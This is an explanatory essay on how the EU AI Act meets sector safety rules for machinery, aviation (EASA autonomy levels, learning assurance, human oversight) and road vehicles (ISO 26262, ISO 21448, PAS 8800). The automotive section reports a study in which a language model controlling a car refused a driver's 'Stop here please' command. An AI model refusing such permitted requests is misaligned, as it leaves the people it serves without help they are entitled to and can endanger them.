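Article 2(13) is in effect a crosswalk with legal consequences, but it's narrower than it looks. It compares the AI Act with sector legislation, while most failure rates and test intervals are in standards, so on this wording a manufacturer can't avoid an AI Act duty by citing a SIL 2 certificate. It also covers only the product route, so the gas-leak tool would get no relief under Annex III. The regulation doesn't set out a method for judging equivalence, and that judgment will be difficult when one law requires effective oversight and the other requires a guard that stops a blade.

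The European Union treated machinery differently, moving the Machinery Regulation from Section A to Section B. As a result, most of the AI Act no longer applies directly to a metal press that uses a neural network to detect people. The Commission must instead add AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation's own Annex III. These must reflect the AI Act's technical requirements, including Article 14, and its rules on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and serious incidents.

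That list omits Article 26, which requires deployers to assign competent overseers. The press manufacturer will still have to design for an overseer, but the AI Act will no longer require the factory to appoint a suitable one. General workplace safety law may fill part of this gap, and anyone mapping Article 14 to machinery should check whether it does. For a lift, the Article 26 duty remains, and the Commission cannot use Article 2(13) to limit it.

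By 1 August 2027, the Commission also has to publish guidelines on fitting AI duties into existing sector procedures. It must ask the European standards bodies for documents that help companies comply with the AI Act and a sector law together. These documents would be official versions of the mappings that companies now make for themselves. They are to build on harmonised standards for the AI Act, most of which don't exist yet.

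### Presumption of conformity

The European Ombudsman describes how a harmonised standard gets its legal effect. The Commission requests the standard, a recognised standards body writes it, and the Commission reviews it. If the review is positive, the Commission publishes a reference to the standard in the *Official Journal*. A manufacturer who follows the standard is then presumed to comply with the requirements it covers, which is called presumption of conformity. A manufacturer may use another method, but has to show that it is good enough.

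The presumption applies only to the legal requirements that the standard covers. The drafts on risk management and human oversight each contain an Annex ZA, which relates the standard to the legal requirements it aims to cover. An analyst can use these annexes as a ready-made crosswalk for the general side of a mapping.

The Commission requested standards for high-risk AI in May 2023, with a deadline of April 2025. According to the European Parliament, the standards bodies missed that date and then a second one in August 2025. *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes how the two main European standards bodies responded. If the public enquiry on a draft goes well, they skip the final vote and leave the comments for the next version. This saves time, but a first edition may contain faults that reviewers have already pointed out, which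 is one more reason for a mapping to cite the edition of each standard.

So far one harmonised standard is available, EN 18286 on quality management. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced its publication on 30 July. It took legal effect as a harmonised standard on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Harmonised standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026). The standard mainly supports Article 17, which places an obligation on the provider's organisation rather than setting technical requirements for the AI system. A lift manufacturer that fully complies with EN 18286 is therefore no closer to being allowed to assess its own AI component.

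The standards on risk management and human oversight were still drafts in autumn 2026. DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026) lists 11 November 2026 as the closing date for Germany's public enquiry on the risk management draft, prEN 18228. The enquiry on human oversight closed a month earlier.

### Do the drafts refer to functional safety?

CEN-CENELEC's draft *AI Risk Management* (2026) follows the approach of product safety, including its definition of risk. But the only other document it requires users to follow is another AI draft, prEN 18229-1, which covers logging, transparency and human oversight. That reference needs updating because the committee now covers each of these subjects in a separate part. The draft takes its definition of a risk management file from ISO 14971, the risk management standard for medical devices. Device manufacturers will recognise much of the vocabulary, but process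 engineers will have to work out for themselves how it relates to safety integrity levels (SILs).

The draft requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but doesn't specify any levels. The gas plant's target of no more than 10⁻⁴ accidents a year could serve as one such criterion, and its layer of protection analysis could be part of the evidence. The draft also allows for other standards or regulations that require specific methods for managing risk, so IEC 61508 could still apply. However, the draft also covers risks to fundamental rights, and a process plant's safety standards contain no criteria for those.

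The contents list of the human oversight draft, published by DIN, includes clauses on disregarding, overriding and reversing an output, and one on "safe state transition". That last phrase could appear in a functional safety standard, but no heading mentions one. Functional safety and AI are being addressed elsewhere, in ISO/IEC TS 22440. Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a Luxembourg government data sheet, lists that document as a project of the international AI committee and not among the European committee's standards. The European Union requires AI Act standards to be consistent with those for Annex I products, but standards can be consistent without referring to each other. A manufacturer could therefore meet an AI standard and a functional safety standard without either one explaining how the evidence for the two fits together.

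### One law for AI, or one for each sector?

The Commission is the main advocate of a general law. It argues that existing legislation gives some protection but not enough for the specific challenges of AI, partly because people often cannot find out why a system made a decision. The recitals of the 2026 regulation list other risks AI brings to any product, including bias, unpredictable behaviour and attacks by third parties. For example, a rule on how fast a press must stop doesn't prompt the manufacturer to check whether the machine's camera recognises someone in a wheelchair.

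A general law also suits suppliers who sell to several industries. Suppose a firm sells the same person detector for lifts and for presses. Before July 2026, both uses came under Section A. The lift version still does, but the press version will have to meet requirements that the Commission has yet to write into machinery law. If the two sets of requirements are worded differently, the supplier may need separate documents for the same neural network.

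Supporters of sector rules worry about duplication. Parliament's statement on the provisional deal, in PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act*, lists "No overlapping rules for machinery product safety" among the main results. Ringstad and colleagues object that general approaches lose touch with the workplace, which is a more technical argument for sector rules. It is strong in the case of human oversight, since no general law can set an operator's response time.

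The regulation gives less justification for moving machinery. It cites possible overlaps and the sector's "specific nature" but doesn't explain why a press needs a sector approach and a lift doesn't. Disagreement over Annex I had already delayed the deal from late April, according to Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), so the different treatment may owe as much to negotiation as to safety.

Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the Act overregulates high-risk AI and that the changes are "more cosmetic than real" because they mostly cause delay. This description fits machinery, where the new requirements must give a level of protection consistent with the AI Act. It fits Article 2(13) less well, because that provision could remove whole duties for some products, although nobody can tell how many until the Commission acts.

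Much of this dispute is about who writes the details and who checks them. A sensible division would keep requirements on data, bias and documentation in the general law, and put response times, safe states and failure rates in sector standards. The joint standards the Commission has to request could do this if people from both fields help write them.

### The voluntary approach in the United States

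The United States has no federal counterpart to the AI Act. The NIST AI Risk Management Framework is voluntary, so following it creates no presumption of conformity, and ignoring it doesn't by itself keep a product off the market. Sector regulators, such as the Food and Drug Administration for medical devices, decide whether a product can be sold. This arrangement largely avoids the European problem of two binding laws for one product. But if a sector's regulator has no rule on automation bias, for instance, a company can leave that row of its mapping empty and still sell the product.

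## How does aviation turn general principles into specifications?

Aircraft come under Section B of the AI Act's Annex I, so most of the Act applies to them only through aviation law. Article 108 amends the EU's basic aviation regulation so that future rules on airworthiness, air traffic management and unmanned aircraft must take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when they deal with AI safety components. *Development of a Holistic Assessment Framework for the Design of AI-Based Automation* (Stroeve, Kirwan and Everdij, 2026) summarises these requirements as risk management, data, documentation and records, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has to turn them into specifications that engineers can meet and inspectors can check.

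Taking a requirement into account allows more discretion than applying it, and EASA will need that discretion for systems that fly without a person watching. Article 108 also refers only to Chapter III, Section 2 of the Act, so it doesn't cover the duty to appoint competent overseers, which is in Article 26, in another section. This omission matters less than it did for the metal press, because pilots and air traffic controllers already need licences, and EASA plans to amend the rules on both.

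### From Article 108 to draft specifications

EASA's terms of reference, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, divide the work into four subtasks. EASA first drafts a regulatory framework for AI in aviation, then generic "acceptable means of compliance", which are methods an applicant knows the authority will accept. The other two subtasks fit this material into the existing rules, first for the domains in Article 108 and then for others, such as aerodromes. The list of rules to amend has 17 entries, from initial airworthiness to ground handling.

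In November 2025, EASA published Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, which it describes as "a new set of detailed specifications" on AI trustworthiness. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the notice covers AI assurance, human factors and ethics for systems that assist people or cooperate with them. Comments closed in March 2026. As of 10 September, EASA had not yet responded to them or published the second notice, which will apply the framework to each domain. Manufacturers can therefore read the draft general specifications, but can't yet tell exactly what they will require of a landing aid on a particular aircraft.

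EASA's *Artificial Intelligence Roadmap 2.0* (2023) reports that the agency was already applying its earlier AI guidance to certification projects through special conditions, which are requirements for a product with features the normal rules don't cover. A mapping for such a project should cite the special condition, because the applicant has to meet it.

Halldale's trade magazine article *Navigating the Runway* shows some of the disagreements over the draft. The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, holds that people must remain "the sole decision-making authority" and warns against rules that could grant AI even limited operational authority in safety-critical settings. It also considers "black box" systems unsuitable for such uses. The regulatory team at CAE, a pilot training company, describes the draft more favourably, as high-level requirements that don't depend on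 a particular technology. EASA points to two limits meant to keep early uses manageable: an initial cap on how critical an AI system's function can be, and a ban on learning during operation. The ban matches TR 5469's restriction on AI in or near a safety function.

### Who decides at each level

EASA classifies AI by how much authority people hand over to it. The levels below follow EASA (2026), a paper for a conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities. The sub-levels follow the blog post *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), which explains the opening chapters of EASA's latest concept paper.

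| Level | What the AI does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information in the background | Has no direct contact with it |
| 1A | Improves what the person perceives | Makes every decision |
| 1B | Helps the person choose a decision or action | Makes every decision |
| 2A (cooperation) | Carries out tasks towards the person's goal | Directs and oversees, and can override at any time |
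| 2B (collaboration) | Pursues a shared goal with the person | Oversees, can override, and remains mainly responsible |
| 3A | Makes and carries out decisions | Supervises remotely and steps in when alerted |
| 3B | Makes and carries out decisions | Has no part in the operation |

*Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* (2025) reproduces EASA's definitions of cooperation (Level 2A) and collaboration (Level 2B). Cooperation follows a task allocation set in advance and "does not imply a shared situation awareness". In collaboration, person and machine can change their strategy and redistribute tasks as they go, so communication is "paramount". The paper places the critical threshold between these two levels, because no AI system in civil aviation yet negotiates with a pilot or starts tasks on its own initiative. A pilot at Level 2A needs to know which tasks the AI has,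 and a pilot at Level 2B also needs to know when that has changed.

Aviation engineers assess the danger of a mistake separately from the AI level, in a safety assessment that rates the consequences of each failure and assigns a development assurance level (DAL), from A for failures that could be catastrophic to E for those with no effect on safety. Air traffic management has its own scale of software assurance levels. The depth of scrutiny then depends on both the AI level and the assurance level. Kandikatla and Radeljić's matrix, by contrast, raises human involvement as risk rises. Under EASA's scheme, a Level 1 tool whose bad advice could be catastrophic would need strong evidence even though a pilot makes every decision.

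Classification can also depend on how people use a system. FOR-DEC AI, a finalist in a competition at EASA's AI conference in September 2026, helps crews organise information and compare options. Its developer, Kairós Aeroespacial, told customers that "the pilot remains the decision-maker", which would suggest Level 1B. As with the gas-leak tool, that description is accurate only if pilots sometimes overrule the system, particularly when it is wrong.

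### Where traceability breaks

For conventional software, DO-178C relies on tracing requirements to code and tests, as described earlier. Suppose a warning is required to sound when another aircraft is less than 25 seconds from its closest approach. A reviewer can find the line that compares the time with 25, and the tests at 24 and 26 seconds. Tracing also works backwards from code to requirements, and the developer has to explain or remove any code that has no requirement behind it.

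Now suppose a neural network decides when to warn. With five hidden layers of 50 nodes each, it has more than 10,000 weights, and none of them corresponds to the 25-second requirement. The developer can trace the code that multiplies the weights, but that code would be the same for a network that warned far too late. EASA acknowledges in its conference paper that passing requirements down from system to component may not fully describe learned behaviour. Stroeve and colleagues cite a gap analysis of existing assurance standards that found the same problem with traceability and a lack of methods for verifying datasets.

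Testing alone can't fill the gap for the most critical functions because, as with SIL 4, it would take too long. The usual target is less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, and supporting that with 95% confidence would take about three billion failure-free hours.

### Learning assurance and the operational domain

EASA's replacement is learning assurance, which moves much of the burden of proof from the code to the data and the training process. A developer has to show that the data are correct, complete and representative, and that the model also works on cases it hasn't seen. The usual development process is V-shaped, with requirements down one side and verification up the other. Learning assurance adds a second V to make a W. In the first V, the developer specifies and checks the data, trains the model and verifies it. In the second, the developer installs the trained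 model on the aircraft's hardware and verifies it again, because it may behave differently there than on a development computer.

The link to requirements now depends on the operational domain, which is the set of conditions in which the whole system is meant to work, and on a more detailed operational design domain (ODD) for the part that contains the AI. According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm*, EASA calls this pair a "proxy" for traceability. An inspector who can't trace an output to a rule can still check whether it occurred within conditions for which the developer has evidence. For a runway detector, the ODD might list ranges of visibility, sun angle, approach angle and runway markings.

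This link is weaker than the one it replaces, because a test at 24 seconds checks a particular rule, while a good result in light fog suggests only that the detector will work in similar fog. EASA therefore asks for evidence that the domain has no untested gaps. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026) traces this requirement to several of the agency's objectives, including DM-08 and LM-16. It also describes one suggested method, which is to divide the domain into small multi-dimensional cells and check each for data and stable behaviour.

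If a developer divides each of *k* conditions into ten ranges, the domain has 10*ᵏ* cells. Four conditions give 10,000 cells, which a simulator can cover, but ten conditions give ten billion. The developer then has to argue that some conditions don't interact or that some combinations never occur, and a reviewer should examine those arguments as closely as the test results.

### A case where every answer is known

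Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, show what a developer can achieve when the requirement is complete. The German Aerospace Center team worked on simplified versions of ACAS X, the planned successor to the equipment that warns pilots of an impending collision. Engineers calculate the best advice for each encounter beforehand and store it in a table. The raw table takes hundreds of gigabytes, and a horizontal version reduced by a factor of about 180 still exceeds 2 gigabytes. A current flight management computer may have 512 megabytes of memory.

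A neural network can imitate the table in much less space, but it will sometimes be wrong, and wrong advice could turn one aircraft towards another. The team therefore trained a network, compared its output with every entry in the table, and stored the entries it got wrong in a small lookup table. In flight, the system would check the lookup table first and use the network only if there was no entry. The best designs had three to five hidden layers of roughly 50 to 100 nodes. These networks reproduced at least 97% of the entries, and the lookup table supplied the rest. The combined system was almost a thousand times smaller than the original table for horizontal manoeuvres and more than ten times smaller for vertical ones.

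This restores traceability, since an inspector can check each output against the table entry that specifies it. But the guarantee applies only to the points in the table, and real aircraft are usually between those points. An earlier version by other researchers covered continuous regions of space, but only with both aircraft at constant speeds and a single value of the time to closest approach. Full versions of ACAS X also cover up to 10,000 times as many states as these simplified ones.

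Few AI components have such a table to learn from. Nobody can write down the correct answer for every image of a runway, which is why developers use a network. Formal proof can verify individual properties. A program called Reluplex proved ten properties of early collision-avoidance networks, but the computation required grows exponentially with network size.

### The standard in between

Christensen and colleagues cite work showing that developers can fit some machine learning, such as runway sign classification, into existing assurance processes up to DAL C. Above that level, they hold that standard verification methods are insufficient and that AI needs its own assurance framework.

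A joint working group of SAE International and EUROCAE, the American and European bodies that write aerospace standards, is preparing a process standard for machine learning, ARP6983/ED-324. Christensen and colleagues call it AS6983 and describe it as forthcoming. It would complement DO-178C, which could still cover the ordinary code around a model. An earlier study sets out the certification argument for a collision-avoidance network as an assurance case and matches the evidence to the draft standard's objectives. Until the standard is final, a mapping that cites one of these objectives should also give the draft's date.

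The standard could matter even more for manufacturers seeking approval in both Europe and the United States. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has also issued initial guidance on certifying AI, but it has no general AI law to build into its rules, so it doesn't need an equivalent of EASA's tracing exercise. If both agencies accepted ARP6983/ED-324, a manufacturer could prepare one set of evidence about its model and add the AI Act material for Europe. *FAA, EASA To Streamline Advanced Aviation Approvals* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the agencies plan regular leadership reviews of certification pathways and flight deck automation.

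For AI tools used on the ground, the decision is instead whether the tool needs qualification, a formal check that it is fit for its purpose. EASA would not necessarily require qualification if someone fully and independently verifies the tool's output. An organisation that relies on the output without such verification should qualify the tool to a level that matches the risk. Another competition finalist, Xcert AI, helps engineers with certification and compliance work. Whether a tool like this needs qualification would depend largely on how independently the engineers check its output, and Siddique's argument about AI-drafted hazard analyses gives a reason to doubt that reviewing a draft is enough.

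### Three objectives traced to the AI Act

In its 2023 roadmap, EASA promised complete traceability to the AI Act once the law was final. A slide in *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, a presentation by Waller, the agency's representative in Southeast Asia, shows part of this for ethics, linking a group of objectives to Articles 9, 10, 13 and 14 of the Act. The first row below follows that slide, the second is an inference from the content of the two documents, and the third follows EASA's stated aim as the blog post reports it.

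| AI Act requirement | EASA's counterpart | Detail still needed for a product |
|---|---|---|
| Article 10(2)(f): examine data for "possible biases that are likely to affect the health and safety of persons" | Objective ET-04, "Unfair bias avoidance" | Which groups to compare, and the largest acceptable difference |
| Articles 10 and 15: representative data and robust performance | Objectives DM-08 and LM-16: show that verification covers the whole ODD | Ranges, size of cells and the evidence required in each |
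| Article 14: effective human oversight | Remote or delegated oversight at Level 3 | Alert criteria, response time and the independence of the overseer |

The ODD row is the closest to a specification, because an inspector could point to an empty cell. The bias row is less specific. A speech recogniser that mishears some controllers' accents would clearly be a safety problem, but an applicant would still have to work out how large a difference in error rates is tolerable.

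The slide also shows that EASA rearranged its guidance to match the four articles listed. The agency moved over-reliance on AI from ethics to human factors, and users' interaction with AI to explainability. It kept an objective on environmental impact, which none of the four articles addresses. A general law can therefore change how a sector organizes its requirements, and the sector can still keep requirements that the law does not impose.

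### What a pilot needs to know

EASA divides explainability by audience. Development explainability gives engineers, certifiers and accident investigators a detailed technical account of the model. Operational explainability gives the user the right information at the right moment and in the right amount. A pilot deciding whether to divert may need to know that the AI has no recent weather report for one airport, but a list of neural network activations would only take up time. EASA's approach is much more specific than the duty in Article 14(4)(c) to make output interpretable, though "the right moment" must still be defined in seconds for each product.

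The human-factors objectives cover display design, teamwork between people and AI, workload, and the handling of errors and failures. EASA's conference paper states that "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough" and calls for a workable role with training, alerts, override and recovery. It suggests that authorities ask whether the expected role is realistic in both normal and abnormal operations, a question that is not explicit in Article 14.

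*Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* tries to make general principles practical with a set of requirements in eight areas, from human-centred design to organisational readiness. Designers can scale the requirements to the maturity of the design and the autonomy of the AI. The paper applies them to a research project in which a pilot and an AI assistant work as a team in the cockpit. This single example shows that designers can use the requirements on a prototype, but it doesn't show that crews then make fewer mistakes.

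The paper's history of the field gives a good reason to put requirements on the design. Before the Second World War, people generally thought that training, motivation and strength of character would prevent errors. Alphonse Chapanis, a US Army lieutenant, then showed that much "pilot error" came from the design of the cockpit, where the landing gear control might be next to the bomb release. Article 14(4)(b), under which overseers should remain aware of automation bias, is closer to the older view. A design requirement could instead make the AI show its recommendation only after the pilot has seen the raw readings.

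The same paper raises a conflict between automatic record-keeping and confidential reporting, which a clause-by-clause match could easily miss. Since the 1970s, US pilots have been able to report their own mistakes to a confidential system that protects them, with few exceptions, from prosecution. AI on the flight deck might report deviations automatically, and the AI Act requires high-risk systems to keep logs. A log can help investigators, but if an airline or prosecutor uses it against a crew, pilots may become less willing to report what the log doesn't show. The European Cockpit Association wants safeguards against punitive use of pilots' data. In the terms of NIST's mapping method, the record-keeping duty supports accident investigation but may be contrary to the reporting system, so the mapping needs a separate row for each relationship.

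### Trying out a broader assessment

Stroeve and colleagues propose a way to assess such conflicts while a design can still change. Their framework covers ten areas, including safety, security, human factors, liability and efficiency. In a seven-step cycle, a team examines critical scenarios, rates each area as acceptable, tolerable or unacceptable, and considers the trade-offs. It then changes the design or takes it to the next stage.

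They tried it on an AI assistant that helps air traffic controllers put aircraft in sequence. The assistant was still at the research stage, as is other AI for cockpits and control rooms, so they describe their findings as qualitative. The trial shows that specialists can work through the cycle for a realistic system, but it gives no evidence about accidents or about whether a regulator would accept the results.

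They criticise conventional functional hazard assessments for assigning assurance levels to parts of a system without showing in detail whether controllers, aircraft and AI will be safe together. This matters for mappings because an assistant could meet its assurance level and still suggest changes so often that the controller loses track of the traffic. The three-colour rating also has a weakness, since a team may tolerate a middling result in one area for the sake of another. A certification authority would need to know in advance which safety results cannot be traded off this way. The framework also excludes generative AI and systems that adapt, so a team assessing a language model would need to supplement it.

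### Level 3 and the missing overseer

EASA published Proposed Issue 03 of its concept paper on 3 June 2026 and took comments until 12 August. The previous issue, the basis for the current rulemaking, covered only up to Level 2. The new draft adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and Level 3, where the human user may be "either remotely present, or not present during the operation" (EASA, 2026). It also covers large language models, under strict limits on criticality. In January 2025, the human-factors paper still assumed that the AI Act kept generative AI out of such roles.

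The draft offers two alternatives to having a person on site. In remote oversight, someone elsewhere intervenes when the system raises an alert. In delegated oversight, an independent technical system does the monitoring instead of a person. According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm*, EASA intends both to satisfy Article 14.

Remote oversight fits the Act's wording fairly well, but it only works if the system detects its own failures. Suppose the system raises an alert in 95% of dangerous failures and the remote supervisor resolves 90% of those in time. Oversight then succeeds in 0.95 × 0.90 = 85.5% of cases, and better supervisor training cannot raise this above 95%. In the other 5%, the system is confidently wrong and raises no alert, like the gas-leak tool that attributes a leak to a faulty detector.

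Delegating oversight to a machine is harder to reconcile with Article 14, which requires that "natural persons" be able to oversee a high-risk system effectively while it is in use. EASA's best defence is probably Article 108, since aviation rules only have to take Article 14 into account. A safety engineer may even prefer an automatic safeguard where a person would be too slow, provided that it doesn't share sensors, training data or assumptions with the system it monitors. But a mapping should then record that the safeguard has replaced human oversight, and shouldn't mark the Article 14 row "equal".

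There may be time to settle this. Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, told Halldale that EASA expects no approvals at Level 2 or 3A before 2035 and none at Level 3B until 2050. Those dates look late given the current pace of AI development, but evidence from operations accumulates much more slowly than new models appear. The draft would let developers collect some of this evidence in "shadow operations", by running a system alongside the real one.

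Proposed Issue 03 would also give credit for net safety benefit. Certification normally considers what happens when a system fails and gives no credit for accidents the system prevents. Under the proposal, an AI system that demonstrably makes an operation safer could qualify for an assurance level one step lower, subject to a minimum level, a decision by an EASA board, and an exclusion for the most catastrophic failures. EASA also insists that AI "cannot lower safety expectations". The two positions are compatible if the whole operation becomes safer even though one component needs less demanding evidence. To show that, the applicant would have to measure how the crew performs without the AI, including in the situations where the AI is most likely to be wrong.

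## How do road-vehicle standards treat the driver, the system and the AI model?

A pilot who oversees AI in a cockpit has a professional licence and regular training, but a driving aid is overseen by whoever is at the wheel. Under ISO 26262, carmakers still count that person's reactions as reducing risk. Cars, like aircraft, come under Section B of the AI Act's Annex I, so the standards affect a carmaker's daily work more than the Act does.

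### Five documents for one car

Suppose a car has an emergency brake that detects pedestrians with a camera and a neural network. If a short circuit makes it brake on an empty road, that is a malfunction, which ISO 26262 covers. If every part works but low sun hides a pedestrian from the camera, the function was not good enough for the situation, which ISO 21448 covers as "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF). If the network misses people in wheelchairs because few appeared in its training images, ISO/PAS 8800 gives methods for finding and correcting the weakness. If the company removes the driver, it has to argue that the whole vehicle is safe without one, and UL 4600 and ISO/TS 5083 cover that argument.

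| Document | What it covers | Edition |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Harm from malfunctions of electrical and electronic systems | 2018 |
| ISO 21448 | Harm from functions that work as designed but not well enough, and from foreseeable misuse | 2022 |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Errors and insufficient performance of AI elements | 2024, due for revision |
| UL 4600 | The safety case for vehicles that operate without human supervision | Third edition, 2023 |
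| ISO/TS 5083 | Design, testing and operation of automated driving at Levels 3 and 4 | 2025, due for revision |

At Level 3 the car drives itself, but a person must take over on request. At Level 4 no one has to take over as long as the car stays within its operational domain.

ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (PAS 8800, 2024) deliberately overlaps with the first two standards. It tailors or extends ISO 26262 to cover an AI system's malfunctions, and extends ISO 21448 to cover its insufficiencies. It also covers AI that ISO 21448 leaves out, such as an engine controller that uses AI to improve performance and does not need to perceive the road. It does not cover hazard analysis, which engineers do for the whole vehicle under the other standards. They pass the resulting requirements to the AI team, so following PAS 8800 will not reveal a hazard that those engineers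 missed.

### Adding up an ASIL

Engineers derive an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL) from ratings of severity (S1 to S3), exposure (E1 to E4) and controllability (C1 to C3, where a higher number means fewer drivers could avoid the harm). A hazard below ASIL A is rated QM, for quality management.

ISO 26262 presents the result as a table with 36 cells, which Abbaspour and colleagues reproduce. All 36 follow from adding the three numbers:

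| S + E + C | Result |
|---|---|
| 10 | ASIL D |
| 9 | ASIL C |
| 8 | ASIL B |
| 7 | ASIL A |
| 6 or less | QM |

Unintended airbag deployment is typically rated ASIL D, a brake light failure ASIL B, and the loss of both rear lights ASIL A. Under the sum, each one-step improvement in controllability lowers the rating by one level until it reaches QM.

### The methods that did not fit

The ASIL determines which methods the standard recommends for software. Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017), in *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, checked whether the methods in the 2011 edition apply to machine learning. They counted 75 techniques, 34 of them for individual software units, and found that about 40% of those 34 did not apply to a trained model at all. One, for instance, forbids reusing a variable name, which has no equivalent in a neural network.

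Many other techniques carried over to neural networks. Testers can try boundary values without knowing what is inside a component, and they can inject faults into a network by breaking links or changing weights. Walk-throughs, in which reviewers go through the code together, would need adapting. But most of the highly recommended techniques that fitted unchanged were for the lower ASILs, which apply to lower-risk hazards.

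Salay and colleagues also found problems that no list of techniques could solve. The table sets their recommendations beside what PAS 8800 now contains.

| Problem in 2017 | Recommendation | In PAS 8800 |
|---|---|---|
| Drivers become complacent and cause harm without any malfunction | Broaden the definition of a hazard | Outside its scope; ISO 21448 covers foreseeable misuse |
| Faults arise in the training data or learning algorithm | Require tools that look for such faults | A model of how AI errors arise, and a clause on safety analysis |
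| A training set replaces the specification | Specify the data and measure its coverage | A life cycle for datasets, from requirements to maintenance |
| A network that does everything from camera to steering has no separate units | Allow machine learning only inside units | No restriction to particular AI methods; an annex on identifying software units within neural networks |
| Techniques assume ordinary code | State the intent of each technique | An annex on the gaps in ISO 26262 for machine learning |

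In ISO's August 2024 draft, the last of these annexes tailors Parts 4 and 6 of ISO 26262, which cover system and software development. The 2017 advice against networks that run from sensor to steering has held up least well. Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues (2024), in *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles*, report that such designs, particularly modular ones, have performed better, and argue that this contributes directly to safety. But an assessor still has to find something inside them to inspect, so the original objection still largely holds.

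PAS 8800 concentrates on helping each project build its own assurance argument, rather than replacing the old techniques with an equally definite list. ISO acknowledges in the introduction that AI varies too much and changes too fast for detailed requirements. Two carmakers could therefore follow PAS 8800 faithfully and set different limits for the same pedestrian detector. A mapping entry that reads "complies with PAS 8800" means little unless it also gives the argument and the limits.

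PAS 8800 is especially brief on AI that misunderstands or refuses what people want. In *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That*, Feakins, Habli and colleagues (2026) gave 30 spoken commands to an open-source system that lets language models choose a car's actions. When a driver said "Stop here please", the oldest of the four models, GPT-3.5 Turbo, refused to help. The paper treats this refusal as a failure of value alignment, which PAS 8800 covers in only a few short sections, and slow responses as a matter for ISO 21448. Three of the models took between 1.8 and 3.7 seconds on average from speech to action, in which time a car at 50 km/h travels 25 to 51 metres. The fourth once took 105 seconds. Newer models may be faster, and 30 commands are too few to estimate failure rates, as the paper says, but the tests show that a stop command can fail even when no part of the system is broken.

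### A battery gauge under two standards

*AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (Skoglund, Warg and colleagues, 2025) shows how to divide a single function between ISO 26262 and PAS 8800. The example function estimates how full an electric car's battery is. If the estimate is too low, the car may keep charging a full battery, which can overheat and, in the worst case, release gas into the passenger compartment. A conventional estimator counts the charge flowing in and out and compares voltages, but the one in the paper uses a neural network that takes in voltage, current and temperature.

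The design puts a simple, non-AI monitor next to the network. It checks voltage and temperature and can block the network's estimate before the battery overheats. The division then looks like this:

| Part | Standard |
|---|---|
| The complete vehicle function | ISO 26262 |
| The monitor | ISO 26262 |
| Processing of inputs and outputs without an AI model | ISO 26262 |
| The AI system as a whole, and the trained network in it | ISO/PAS 8800 |

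ISO 21448 does not come into it because the function has no complex sensors such as cameras or radar.

The team treated the estimator as a sensor to decide what the network itself must do. According to ISO 26262, a sensor usually fails by going out of range, being off by a constant amount, getting stuck at a plausible value, or oscillating. The team assigned each countermeasure in the standard to either the monitor or the AI part, which left three requirements for the AI part. The system must detect stuck or oscillating signals during operation, test patterns must reveal stuck signals and constant errors, and the system must respond properly to inputs outside the valid range. The company also has to show that the training data are representative and keep checking that they still match the cars on the road. None of these requirements sets a numerical limit, so a manufacturer would still have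 to decide, for example, how many seconds a stuck signal may go undetected.

The experiment covered part of the second concern. A computer stores each reading as 64 binary digits, and the team forced one digit at a time to stay at 0 or 1 while a network estimated the charge of a discharging battery. Faults in the voltage signal caused the largest errors, followed by current and then temperature. Digits stuck at 0 distorted the temperature data more than the other inputs, but these temperature faults affected the estimates least. An engineer can't tell which faults are most dangerous from the damaged data alone, because the network gives its inputs different weights.

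A range check would not be enough, because a stuck digit can leave a wrong reading within the network's input range of 0 to 1. If the eleventh digit sticks at 1, a reading of 0.4 becomes 1.6, which any range check would catch. But a reading of 0.8 becomes 0.2 if the same digit sticks at 0, and that looks normal. For voltage, this error would also make the battery seem emptier than it is, which is the dangerous direction.

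The study can't confirm that last step, because it reports the size of the errors but not whether the estimates were too high or too low. Its data also include no charging, although the hazard is overcharging. The study leaves testing the monitor for later work, but the monitor relies on voltage too. If it shares a sensor with the network, one fault could mislead both, as in the gas plant. The standards are clearly separated on paper, but someone has to be responsible for any wiring that falls under more than one of them.

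### How a QM part can cause a crash

The battery team began with a known hazard, but a QM rating can stop an investigation before it gets that far, according to Abbaspour and colleagues at the chip company Qualcomm. Their example, mentioned earlier, is a feature for hands-free driving on motorways. A car's AI perception system mistakes an ordinary road for the motorway beside it, so the car offers the feature. The driver accepts and lets go of the wheel, and the car leaves its lane and hits something.

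The ratings are S2, E2 and C2, which add up to 6 and therefore give QM. Under ISO 21448, the developer still has to assess the remaining risk, because the initial screening does not use exposure and both severity and controllability are above zero. This difference is a good reason not to treat QM as proof of harmlessness, but it is a weaker criticism of ISO 26262, which is not meant to cover a function that works as designed.

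The QM rating is also sensitive to how quickly drivers react. If drivers with their hands off the wheel react too slowly for C2, the controllability rating becomes C3, the sum becomes 7, and the same hazard is ASIL A. Abbaspour and colleagues make the related point that drivers may not know which conditions the feature needs, so they would struggle to notice that it should not have switched on.

The paper goes on to derive requirements for the perception system, as an illustration of PAS 8800. Among them:

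- It classifies the road correctly at least 99% of the time, with no more than one false classification in ten hours.
- It calculates its confidence at least five times a second, and if this falls below 0.80, the car alerts the driver and starts to slow down within 100 milliseconds.
- Its accuracy varies by no more than 2% between urban, suburban and rural roads, or between dry and wet ones.

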